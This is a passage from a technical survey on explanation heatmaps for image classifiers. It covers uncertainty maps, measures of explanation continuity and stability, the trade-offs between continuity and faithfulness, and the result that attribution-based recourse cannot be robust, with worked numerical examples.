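In one of their examples, a photograph of a cat gets a belief of 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with a vacuity of 0.28 and a high dissonance of 0.70. The dissonance map marks the face and upper body, where the heatmaps for cat and dog overlap, which is close to what a user would want to know about an uncertain prediction.

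The vacuity map is less useful. Its value at each location is 1 minus the belief-weighted sum of the class heatmaps. If the network is certain that the picture is a cat, the map is the cat heatmap with its values inverted, and a blank wall behind the cat appears highly uncertain. Jeong and colleagues report that deleting low-vacuity pixels first raised the network's uncertainty more than deleting high-vacuity pixels first, but one would expect the same result from any reasonable heatmap with its values inverted.

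The dissonance map did better than a random ordering would. Across five image datasets, deleting its highest-ranked pixels first reduced dissonance by 0.14 more on average than deleting its lowest-ranked pixels first. The evidence is weak for two of the datasets, because only five of the handwritten digits and 33 of the brain scans tested had any dissonance to remove. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps spread the whole image's uncertainty over its pixels. The maps don't measure how uncertain the network would be if it saw only the face or only the body.

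Roddan and colleagues instead make a heatmap for each of many dropout runs. They show the average heatmap as the explanation and, as a measure of risk, each pixel's standard deviation divided by its mean. Users can then see which parts of the heatmap to rely on, but uncertainty in those parts doesn't always mean the prediction is uncertain. If two patches contribute 1 and 0.5 to the score in one run, and 0.5 and 1 in the next, both look unreliable although the score is 1.5 each time.

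Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested a similar method that uses each feature's variance across the runs. They altered one feature at a time and checked whether it moved up the ranking of causes of uncertainty. On a table of wine measurements, the altered feature moved up when they used gradients or relevance propagation. On handwritten digits, they inverted the colours of small patches, and the altered patches moved down the ranking with every method. The test may be partly at fault, since inverting a patch doesn't necessarily make a network less sure. But the methods also disagreed about which pictures had good explanations, with correlations below 0.5 on most measures.

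The case for explaining doubt separately is strong, but the pixel maps meant to do this are not yet reliable. Naming the classes involved may be a better start. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits the uncertainty that comes from the model's own ignorance among the classes, so that the shares add up to approximately the total. It divides each class's variation across runs by that class's average probability, because an unlikely class has little room to vary and would otherwise seem unimportant. The resulting short list of uncertain classes doesn't show where in the picture the doubt arises, but a user who knows that the rival class is "dog" can ask for a heatmap of "cat rather than dog".

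## What continuity requires and how it is measured

Suppose someone blurs a photograph of a cat a little at a time. The classifier's confidence in "cat" falls from 99.8% to 82% and then to 51%, and finally the label changes to "dog". Each picture is almost identical to the one before it, so a user would expect the same of the heatmaps. But the user would also expect the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" to differ. Meeting both expectations limits how an explanation can depend on the decision and the confidence.

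### The requirement and a way to measure it

Montavon and colleagues use "explanation continuity" to mean that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Other papers call this stability or robustness. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found the terminology inconsistent.

Montavon and colleagues assume that the model's output is continuous, so that a slight change to the image changes the output only slightly. The class scores and probabilities of ordinary networks meet this assumption, but the decision does not, because it switches abruptly from "cat" to "dog".

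They measure continuity by the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the list of relevance values in the heatmap for picture $x$. The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in relevance, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. If the heatmap jumps, the ratio grows without limit as the two pictures on either side of the jump get closer together.

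Their example is the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of two inputs. For inputs that are not negative, a small ReLU network can compute it exactly:

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.01 for both. Gradient times input attributes the whole output to the larger coordinate, so the explanation changes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The absolute changes add up to 2.02, which is about 143 times the distance between the inputs. For the closer pair (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), the ratio is about 1,416.

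Relevance propagation with the positive-only rule instead works backwards through the network. At (1.01, 1), the three terms of the formula contribute 0.005, 0 and 1.005 to the output. The 0.005 goes entirely to $x_1$, because $x_2$ has a negative weight in that term. The 1.005 splits in proportion to the inputs, into 0.505 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The totals are 0.51 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, and these swap at (1, 1.01).

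| Method | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| Relevance propagation | (0.51, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51) | 1.4 |

For relevance propagation, no other pair of inputs gives a higher ratio than this one.

Maxima are common in image classifiers. Many networks have max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest output in each group of neighbouring units. Bach and colleagues originally passed all the relevance to the strongest unit, which causes the same jump. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the units' outputs, which keeps the explanation continuous. The margin over the runner-up also contains a maximum, taken over the other classes' scores, so its heatmap jumped in the earlier three-class example when the car's score overtook the dog's.

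Continuity isn't enough to determine one correct explanation, because two continuous methods can explain the same function differently. For the inputs 2 and 1, the proportional pooling rule gives relevances of 1.33 and 0.67, while relevance propagation through the ReLU network above gives 1.5 and 0.5.

Montavon and colleagues also tested a real network by sliding a handwritten "2" from left to right across the image and tracking the total relevance in each quarter. The network's output changed fairly little, but the totals from squared gradients and from gradient times input changed strongly. Only relevance propagation gave reasonably continuous results. The test used a single digit and produced curves rather than a number, but it shows that the jumps in the two-input example also occur in a trained classifier.

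### What different measures hold fixed

Later measures differ in which pairs of inputs they compare and in what they compare the change in the explanation with:

| Measure | Inputs compared | Change in the explanation is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz stability | Neighbours | Change in the input |
| Max-sensitivity | Neighbours | Nothing |
| Max-sensitivity at equal output | Neighbours with the same output | Nothing |
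| Relative stability | Neighbours with the same class | Change in the input, the internal representation or the class scores |
| Semantic continuity | Steps in a gradual transformation | Change in the transformation or the confidence |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the local version of the ratio in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It takes the maximum only over inputs near the one of interest, because they saw no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs.

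Definitions of the measure differ on whether these neighbours may have a different predicted class. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) requires both inputs to have the same predicted class. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which compares such definitions, states the measure without that condition. With the condition, a jump in the explanation at the boundary between two classes doesn't count as a fault.

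Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input, without the division used in the local ratio. It has the practical advantage of staying finite as long as the relevance values do, whereas the local ratio can be infinite for the gradients of ReLU networks. On handwritten digits, they measured 0.56 for gradient times input, 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.35 for Shapley values. On small colour photographs, the order was the same but the values were about twice as high or more. Subhash and colleagues point out that a limit on max-sensitivity still allows abrupt jumps if they are small enough.

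All these measures are based on the worst case, so a single isolated jump can determine the result. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) also defines an average over the neighbourhood. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the probability that similar inputs get similar explanations. It proves that if a classifier is smooth near most inputs, its explanations tend to be stable there too.

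Bhatt and colleagues expect nearby inputs to have similar explanations only if the model's outputs are also similar, and their formal definition compares only inputs with exactly the same output. Two nearby pictures classified as cats with 82% and 85% confidence must have similar explanations if "output" means the label, but the definition doesn't compare them if it means the probability. The jump in the example of the maximum counts as a fault on either reading, because both inputs have the output 1.01.

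Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour differs, even if the inputs are close and the class is the same. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then slightly moved some of them. The moved points kept their class, but the network's internal representations of some now looked more like those of the other class. They therefore measure *relative stability* by dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the internal representation, or the change in the class scores.

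In tests on credit, bail and income data, none of the explanation methods was completely stable. All methods had lower median instability relative to the input than relative to the representation or the scores. But these three measures divide by different quantities, so the lower values don't mean that explanations follow the input more closely than they follow the model.

The choice of measure can even reverse which picture has the more stable heatmap. The toy classifier from earlier, with the cat score $2x_1 + x_2$, shows this for heatmaps made from the probability gradient. The values are for very small changes, except that max-sensitivity uses a radius of 0.1:

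| Instability of the probability gradient | Image A (81.8%) | Image B (99.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0.47 | 0.012 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.048 | 0.0014 |
| Relative to the input | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Relative to the class scores | 0.90 | 1.4 |

By the first two measures, B's heatmap is more than 30 times as stable as A's, but only because it is about 60 times fainter and so has less relevance to lose. By the two relative measures, A's heatmap is more stable. Comparisons of stability between confident and doubtful predictions therefore depend on whether the measure corrects for the strength of the heatmap. Percentages, however, become huge when a relevance value starts near zero and are undefined when it starts at zero. In the example of the maximum, gradient times input raises the relevance of $x_2$ from 0 to 1.01, an increase that cannot be expressed as a percentage.

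These measures also assume that a method always gives the same heatmap for the same picture, which Dembinsky and colleagues treat as a separate property, *consistency*. Methods that use random masks or samples, such as LIME and RISE, are not quite consistent. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) measures consistency by explaining the same input 50 times and counting how many of the top-ranked features have clearly separate ranges of scores. On four tabular datasets, SHAP's rankings were generally more reliable than LIME's. Poor consistency can look like poor continuity. If a relevance value varies by 0.01 between runs and the two pictures are only 0.001 apart, the ratio is about 10, even if the explanation would be perfectly continuous without the random variation.

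Continuity also doesn't follow from other good properties. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists four requirements for reliable explanations, one of which is stability under small changes to the input, and proves that a measure can meet any three of them and fail the fourth. A user can't judge continuity from a single heatmap either. Every continuity measure that Dembinsky and colleagues found involves changing the input or the model and comparing the results.

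### Explanations that never change

A heatmap that always marks the centre of the picture gets a perfect score on every ratio and sensitivity measure above. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity on their own measure, so they recommend measuring sensitivity together with faithfulness.

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, tries to exclude constant explanations with a rule called *separability*, which requires different inputs to have different explanations. The rule is too weak, because adding a millionth of the picture's own brightness to a constant heatmap would satisfy it. It is also too strict, because two different pictures can have the same correct explanation. For example, the toy classifier's cat score has the gradient (2, 1) for every picture, which accurately describes how the score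 responds.

Honegger's version of stability for classifiers requires explanations of inputs with the same predicted class to fall into the same cluster. For example, explanations of transactions that a bank's classifier labels as fraud should resemble each other more than they resemble explanations of those it labels as legitimate. Explanations may vary with confidence, but only within the cluster. This requirement could penalise correct explanations, such as the probability heatmaps in the earlier three-class example, which ranked the patches in opposite order for two pictures of the same class.

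### Semantic continuity

Many pixel values can change a lot while a person hardly notices a difference in what the picture shows, as when a handwritten digit moves sideways by one pixel. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures continuity along a gradual transformation, such as a circle that slowly becomes a triangle. The further the transformation has gone, the more the explanation should differ from that of the original picture.

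This works only if the classifier registers the transformation. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation may have no reason to change. Huang and colleagues therefore give a second definition based on the classifier's confidence. Let $x_0$ be the original picture, $x_s$ and $x_t$ two transformed versions, $p_B$ the confidence in the new class and $D$ a distance between explanations. Then

$$p_B(x_s) > p_B(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; D\big(R(x_s), R(x_0)\big) > D\big(R(x_t), R(x_0)\big)$$

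This definition is the most direct requirement in the continuity literature that explanations change with confidence. A heatmap that stays the same while the confidence changes violates it.

Their first experiments used a small network that distinguished circles from triangles with 100% accuracy. They rotated a triangle, reduced the contrast of both shapes, and turned a circle into a triangle. In a harder experiment, they trained a larger network (ResNet-18) to detect glasses on computer-generated faces. They then added glasses to 48 faces, in 20 steps each.

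The table shows how well the order of changes in the explanation matched the order of changes in the picture (for the shapes) or in the confidence (for the faces). A value of 1 means the same order, "none" means no statistically significant match, and a dash means no figure was reported.

| Series | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle rotates by 30 degrees | 0.83 | none | 0.97 | – |
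| Contrast falls | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 | – |
| Circle becomes triangle | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.59 | – |
| Glasses, detected | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Glasses, missed | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Frame without lenses, taken for glasses | 0.78 | none | 0.92 | none |
| Frame without lenses, not taken for glasses | none | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM was numerically the most continuous method, although they thought Kernel SHAP's heatmaps of the faces looked best. Each of the four rows of results for faces describes a single face, so the ranking is tentative.

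LIME gave the same heatmap for the rotating triangle at every angle, even though the triangle's corners had moved. This constant explanation would count as perfectly continuous under the ratio measures, but it fails semantic continuity, which requires the explanation to change.

However, semantic continuity concerns only the order of the changes, not their size. A heatmap can satisfy the definition perfectly even if it barely changes for ten steps, jumps, and then barely changes again, while one that changes smoothly but returns to an earlier pattern fails. The definition is thus closer to mathematical monotonicity than to continuity. It may also favour methods that build the classifier's confidence into their heatmaps. RISE weights its masks by this confidence, so its heatmaps can change with the confidence even if the marked regions stay the same.

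### Why a continuous explanation must vary within a class

Ordinary continuity is defined without reference to confidence, but it rules out explanations that depend only on the decision. In a classifier whose cat score is $x_1$ and whose dog score is $x_2$, the score of the predicted class is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the function from Montavon and colleagues' example. Its gradient is (1, 0) for every input classified as a cat and (0, 1) for every input classified as a dog, whether the confidence is 51% or 99.8%, so the gradient is discontinuous where the decision changes.

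No explanation that depends only on the decision can avoid this jump, unless it is the same for both classes:

1. All cats have the same explanation, and so do all dogs.
2. Some pictures of cats and dogs are as close together as one likes, on either side of the boundary between the classes.
3. If the explanation is continuous, the explanations of such a pair must also be as close together as one likes.
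4. These are always the same two explanations, so they can be arbitrarily close only if they are identical.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies at every boundary between two classes. Any picture can fade gradually into any other, crossing such boundaries on the way, so a continuous explanation that is constant within each class must be the same for all classes. That explanation may be true of the model, like the gradient (2, 1) of the toy classifier, but it can't show why one picture is a cat and another a dog. A continuous explanation that does show this must vary within at least one class.

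A continuous explanation need not vary in step with confidence, though. Suppose that the explanation is $(w, 1-w)$, where $w$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the margin $x_1 - x_2$ goes from −1 to 1, and stays at 0 or 1 outside that range. This explanation is continuous, and it varies only where the leading class has less than 73% confidence. The pictures (2, 0.5) and (6.5, 0.5) have margins of 1.5 and 6, which give confidences of 82% and 99.75%. Both get the explanation (1, 0), so continuity alone doesn't require different heatmaps for a cat at 82% and a cat at 99.8%.

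An explanation can also vary while the confidence stays the same. Image A and the earlier toy picture (0.25, 1) both have a confidence of 82%, but gradient times input changes smoothly from (1, 0.5) for Image A to (0.5, 1) for the toy picture.

The result is stricter if there is a limit on how fast the explanation may change. In the explanation $(w, 1-w)$ above, the largest ratio is 1, with straight-line distances for both the explanation and the input. If the limit were 0.5, the transition would have to be twice as wide. Centred on the boundary, it would cover margins from −2 to 2, or confidences of up to 88%. The picture at 82% would then get (0.875, 0.125), while the one at 99.75% would still get (1, 0). (One could keep all the cats' explanations identical by moving the whole transition to the dogs' side, but the dogs' explanations would then have to vary even more.)

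So the answer for two particular photographs depends on how close they are to the boundary and what rate of change is acceptable. Nobody has settled on an acceptable rate. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures of explanation quality come with clear thresholds.

### What to do at the boundary

The simplest response is to accept the jump, since an explanation of a decision that changes abruptly may reasonably change abruptly too. Montavon and colleagues' requirement assumes a continuous output, and Agarwal and colleagues' measures exempt the jump by comparing only inputs that the model assigns to the same class. But under that condition, any explanation that is constant within each class gets a perfect score, even if it marks one random patch for all cats and another for all dogs. Dropping the condition creates a different problem because, as Subhash and colleagues observe, a strict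 limit on the rate of change makes explanations insensitive to all small changes to the input, including those that change the prediction.

Accepting a jump in explanations could mislead users most near the decision boundary. Two almost identical X-rays could get opposite classifications with entirely different heatmaps, and each heatmap would make its classification look clear-cut.

Another option is to explain the same class throughout. In the classifier with scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, gradient times input for the cat score is $(x_1, 0)$ on both sides of the boundary, so the explanation doesn't jump. But when the classifier chooses "dog", the heatmap still explains the cat score and leaves out the patch that led to the decision.

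Explaining the margin between the two classes avoids both problems. For cat minus dog, gradient times input is $(x_1, -x_2)$. At (1.01, 1) this is (1.01, −1), which adds up to a margin of 0.01 for cat. At (1, 1.01) it is (1, −1.01), which adds up to a margin of 0.01 for dog. The explanation hardly changes between these inputs, and it correctly shows strong evidence on both sides that almost cancels out. Since the total equals the margin, this explanation varies with confidence throughout both classes.

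This works only if the order of subtraction stays fixed. Software that always subtracts the losing class's score from the winning class's would flip every sign at the boundary, from (1.01, −1) to (−1, 1.01), with a ratio of 284. With three or more classes, the rival class must stay fixed too, because a margin heatmap, unlike a probability heatmap, jumps whenever the runner-up changes.

None of these choices removes jumps that come from the network itself. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which can happen far from any decision boundary.

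### Jumps caused by rescaling

Even if an explanation is continuous, dividing each heatmap by its maximum value can introduce jumps. The division is harmless as long as the maximum stays well above zero, but it magnifies tiny differences when all the relevance values are close to zero.

Take two almost black pictures in the toy classifier with the cat score $2x_1 + x_2$:

| | Picture (0.01, 0) | Picture (0, 0.01) | Ratio |
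|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 2.1 |
| The same, rescaled to a maximum of 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |

The classifier is almost undecided about both pictures, with confidences of 50.5% and 50.2%. The original heatmaps show almost no evidence for either, but the rescaled ones strongly highlight opposite patches. If the brightness were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio for the rescaled heatmaps would be ten times as high. A completely black picture has no rescaled heatmap, because rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero.

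A simple remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the two heatmaps become (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the ratio falls to 21. Using one fixed scale for all pictures would remove the problem, but might make the faintest heatmaps hard to see.

This gives a reason to let the marks fade that doesn't depend on how users read colours. If different patches can supply the evidence in different pictures, a heatmap that shows only the pattern of the evidence, always at full strength, must change abruptly where the evidence falls to zero. A continuous heatmap must fade as the evidence approaches zero. In the toy classifier, where all the evidence is for "cat", this happens when confidence is close to 50%.

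## When continuity conflicts with faithfulness and with usable advice

A continuous explanation can still be wrong, and a correct one may not help someone who wants a different result. Continuity can conflict with faithfulness if the model's output changes abruptly. It can also conflict with usable advice, because two nearly identical images may need opposite changes to get the same result. The conflict with faithfulness is often avoidable, but the conflict with advice is unavoidable for some models.

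### Jumps that come from the model

Critics often complain that plain gradients differ too much between similar inputs. Potyka and colleagues reply that researchers have mainly seen this when they masked words or pixels, and that neural networks can react abruptly to such large changes. A faithful explanation should then change abruptly too. They would require stable explanations only if the model is stable, because otherwise the explanation would show what the user expects instead of what the model does.

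Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, suggest the same cause for the instability of their own method, Greedy-AS. It looks for a set of pixels in which a very small change is enough to flip the class. They took the top 20% of pixels for handwritten digits and measured the largest share of this set that was replaced when the picture changed slightly:

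| Method | Share of top pixels replaced |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.85 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 |
| Expected gradients | 0.20 |

Greedy-AS was the least stable method apart from the random ranking, but it did best on a deletion test that replaced pixels with random values. Hsieh and colleagues believe that its instability may largely reflect the model's own, since the method follows the boundary between classes closely. They didn't test this, and some of the instability could be sampling noise, because Greedy-AS estimates each pixel's importance from 5,000 random sets of pixels. Stability and faithfulness didn't simply trade off. Expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines, were the most stable method and came second on the deletion test.

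### Comparing the explanation with the output

To find out whether a jump comes from the model or from the explanation method, one can compare the change in the explanation with the change in the output. Suppose a model's score is 0 up to a brightness of 1, and then rises by 100 for every unit of brightness. A decomposition of this score has to rise just as steeply. In the earlier example of the maximum of two inputs, however, gradient times input jumped although the output stayed the same. Where several numbers change, the table gives the sum of their absolute changes:

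| | Change in input | Change in output | Change in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep score, from 1 to 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum, from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) | 0.02 | 0 | 2.02 |

The explanation is very unstable in both rows, but only the second row points to a fault in the method.

A jump of this kind must make the explanation inaccurate somewhere. At (1.01, 1), gradient times input assigns 1.01 to the first patch, which predicts that blackening the patch would lower the output by 1.01. At (1, 1.01), it assigns the same patch 0. Blackening the patch actually lowers the output by 0.01 in the first case and 0 in the second. The predicted drops differ by 1.01 but the actual drops differ by only 0.01, so at least one prediction must be off by 0.5 or more, and here the first is off by 1.

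Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They define the *infidelity* of an explanation as its average squared error in predicting how the output responds to a chosen set of changes:

$$\text{infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot R(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is the explanation, $f$ is the model's output and $I$ is what the change removes from the picture. If the explanation's predictions vary much more between neighbouring pictures than the outputs do, the infidelity must be high for at least one of them.

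The comparison has to use the kind of change the explanation is meant to describe. For tiny changes, the gradient of the maximum is correct on both sides of the jump, because the output responds only to the first patch at (1.01, 1) and only to the second at (1, 1.01). The jump is therefore faithful if the user wants to know the effect of dimming a patch slightly, but unfaithful if the user wants to know the effect of blacking it out.

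### Why moderate smoothing can help both

The obvious way to stabilise an explanation is to average it over many slightly altered copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Yeh and colleagues show that this can make the explanation more faithful, although one might expect the opposite.

They give the example of a function of two inputs whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although its output changes smoothly. Between (20, 11.9) and (20, 12.1), the output rises only from 16 to 16.1, but the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere.

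Suppose the second input rises from 11.9 to 15.9. The output rises by 2, to 18. The plain gradient predicts no change, while the averaged gradient correctly predicts a rise of 4 × 0.5 = 2. But if the second input rises by only 0.05, the output stays at 16, so the plain gradient is right and the averaged one is wrong.

The model in this example is stable, so by Potyka and colleagues' own rule its explanation should be stable too. But the gradient, which they prove is the only faithful attribution for very small changes, flips back and forth. (Their proof doesn't apply at the function's corners, but rounding these off would not stop the flipping.) To resolve this conflict, we have to decide how large a change the explanation should predict.

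Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging never makes the explanation's max-sensitivity larger than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation nearby. Their result for infidelity has conditions:

$$\text{infidelity after} \leq \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity before}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model reacts similarly across the neighbourhood while the explanation's predictions vary a lot. $C_2$ is small if the explanation's errors point in different directions and cancel when averaged. Smoothing is certain to help only if the fraction is below 1. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the result for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but it is informative only below 0.25, because the divisor is negative above that.

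In their experiments, smoothing usually lowered both quantities. Each figure is an average over 50 pictures, and infidelity is comparable only within a row:

| Data and method | Max-sensitivity before | After | Infidelity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
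| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing made the explanations for digits much more stable and faithful. It made those for ImageNet photographs about twice as stable but hardly more faithful, so the safer conclusion there is that smoothing did not harm faithfulness.

Past a certain point, smoothing explanations further makes them more continuous but less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues gradually widened the averaging on digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

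### Advice that has to change direction

Some users want to know how to get a different result. If an automated check rejects someone's passport photograph, that person needs *recourse*, a change they can make that would get the photograph accepted.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether an attribution can give such advice and also be continuous. They read the attribution as a direction: a positive number means "increase this feature" and a negative number means "decrease it". The user can change the input by a distance of at most $\delta$ and is satisfied if the benefit $u(x, y)$ of moving from $x$ to $y$ is at least $\tau$. An attribution $R$ is *recourse sensitive* if it always points towards a satisfactory input:

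$$R(x) = \alpha(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \text{ with } \|y - x\| \leq \delta,\; u(x, y) \geq \tau$$

This requirement is lenient. The attribution can have any length and point in any direction that leads to a satisfactory input, and if no such input is within reach, it can be anything. The definition can also exclude changes that the user can't make, such as becoming younger.

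Even so, continuity can make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the model computes $f(x) = x^2$, and a user is accepted if $f(x)$ is at least 1. The user can change $x$ by at most 1.

1. A user at $x = -0.1$ must move left. Moving left by 0.9 reaches −1, where $f = 1$. Moving right reaches at most 0.9, where $f$ is only 0.81.
2. A user at $x = 0.1$ must move right, for the same reason.
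3. A recourse-sensitive attribution is therefore negative at −0.1 and positive at 0.1.
4. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between.
5. But every user in between can get accepted by moving, and an attribution of zero gives no direction.

So no attribution for this model can be both continuous and recourse sensitive. Fokkema and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any reach $\delta$ and for a wide range of goals. The goal may be a preferred class, a higher score, or a given percentage increase in probability, so the theorem also covers users who only want to raise the model's confidence. The proof mainly requires that the benefit dep
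end only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that the user have enough room to move.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model. In the toy classifier, brightening both patches raises confidence in "cat" for every picture, so the advice never has to change direction. But Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models that aren't this simple, including decision trees and neural networks. It arises along any line where some users must move left, others must move right, and those in between can do either.

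### The rejected profile picture

Their main example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In their simplified version, an automated check squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is at least 5,961. The two averages must therefore differ by at least about 77 brightness levels, but either can be the brighter one.

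This is the $x^2$ example again, with the brightness difference as $x$. Suppose a user can change the difference by at most 80 levels. If the person is 5 levels lighter than the background, the user must lighten the person further or darken the background. If the person is 5 levels darker, the user needs the opposite advice, even though the two pictures look almost the same.

A heatmap has many values, so a continuous one need not be zero everywhere at the point where the advice changes direction. But somewhere between the two pictures, following the heatmap must brighten or darken the person and the background equally on average, which leaves the difference in brightness between them unchanged.

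Fokkema and colleagues made 53 such pictures from one icon and tried several explanation methods. They show the heatmaps for two rejected pictures:

| Method | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | useful advice | zero everywhere |
| LIME, regions chosen automatically | useful advice | zero everywhere |
| LIME, person and background as the two regions | no useful advice | the same large positive value everywhere |
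| SHAP | no useful advice | the same tiny negative value everywhere |

The three gradient methods share a row because they give the same pattern for this model. All the heatmaps for the second picture are useless as advice. The gradient is zero only if the person and the background are equally bright on average, so this picture is the case $x = 0$. The user could have fixed the picture by darkening the background.

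The theorem guarantees only that a continuous method fails somewhere, possibly at a single point. For $f(x) = x^2$, SmoothGrad gives $2x$ whatever the amount of noise, which points the right way for every user except one at exactly 0. Users very close to 0 get the right direction, but its magnitude is so small that they might not notice it. Rescaling it to a fixed magnitude would make it visible but also bring back a jump at 0.

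Integrated gradients can fail much more widely. Fokkema and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at 0, and a user who wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A user at $x = 2$ who can move by 1 should go right, where the output falls from 0.018 to 0.0001. The attribution is −0.98, which as advice means moving left, but that raises the output to 0.37. Every user far enough to the right gets the same wrong advice.

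The attribution correctly shows that the output is low because $x$ is far from 0. The problem comes from reading the minus sign as an instruction, not from continuity.

### Ways around the theorem

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first if a method can't offer both recourse and continuity. *Counterfactual explanations*, which show the user the nearest input that would be accepted, always provide recourse if it is within reach. For $f(x) = x^2$, the advice would be to subtract 0.99 for a user at −0.01 and to add 0.99 for a user at 0.01. The advice jumps only where two accepted inputs tie for nearest. Such points are rare in a mathematical sense, but every user close to one has a neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be all users.

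Another option is to use only models for which the conflict can't arise. If the user wants a particular class and can change the features freely, the conflict can't arise when the accepted inputs form a *convex* set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves gradually as the user's input changes. The toy classifier meets this condition, but the profile-picture check doesn't, because the midpoint between a light person on a dark background and a dark person on a light one is a uniform grey, which the check rejects. Fokkema and colleagues consider this restriction unworkable in general.

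Whether the conflict arises depends on how far users can move as well as on the model. If users in the $x^2$ example can move by only 0.8, those between −0.2 and 0.2 can't get accepted. Their attribution can take any value, so the conflict disappears because it can pass through zero without misleading anyone. Fokkema and colleagues prove an exact condition of this kind for users who can change only one feature at a time. In one dimension, a continuous attribution exists only if the users told to go left can be separated from those told to go right.

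Describing the input differently can also help. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected profile picture, whichever part is lighter. The user then has to work out how to do it, which is easy for contrast but might not be for the features of a real network.

The most promising suggestion is to give several pieces of advice at once. A user at 0 could learn that −1 and 1 would both be accepted. Fokkema and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary idea, and it doesn't remove every jump. If the list contains only the options within the user's reach, it changes abruptly from "left" to "left or right" to "right" as $x$ passes through 0. A list of both targets with their distances changes smoothly. The distances are 0.9 and 1.1 at −0.1, 1 and 1 at 0, and 1.1 and 0.9 at 0.1. The user can then decide which target is feasible.

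An explanation of why an outcome occurred can still be continuous. For $f(x) = x^2$ with a baseline of 0, a decomposition attributes $x^2$ to $x$. This attribution is 0.01 at both −0.1 and 0.1, and falls to 0 at $x = 0$. It is continuous, adds up to the output, and correctly shows that the user was rejected because $x$ is too close to 0. It doesn't indicate which way to change $x$, but someone who asks why a photograph was classified as a cat usually isn't asking how to change the classification.

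### Stable heatmaps that can't tell classes apart

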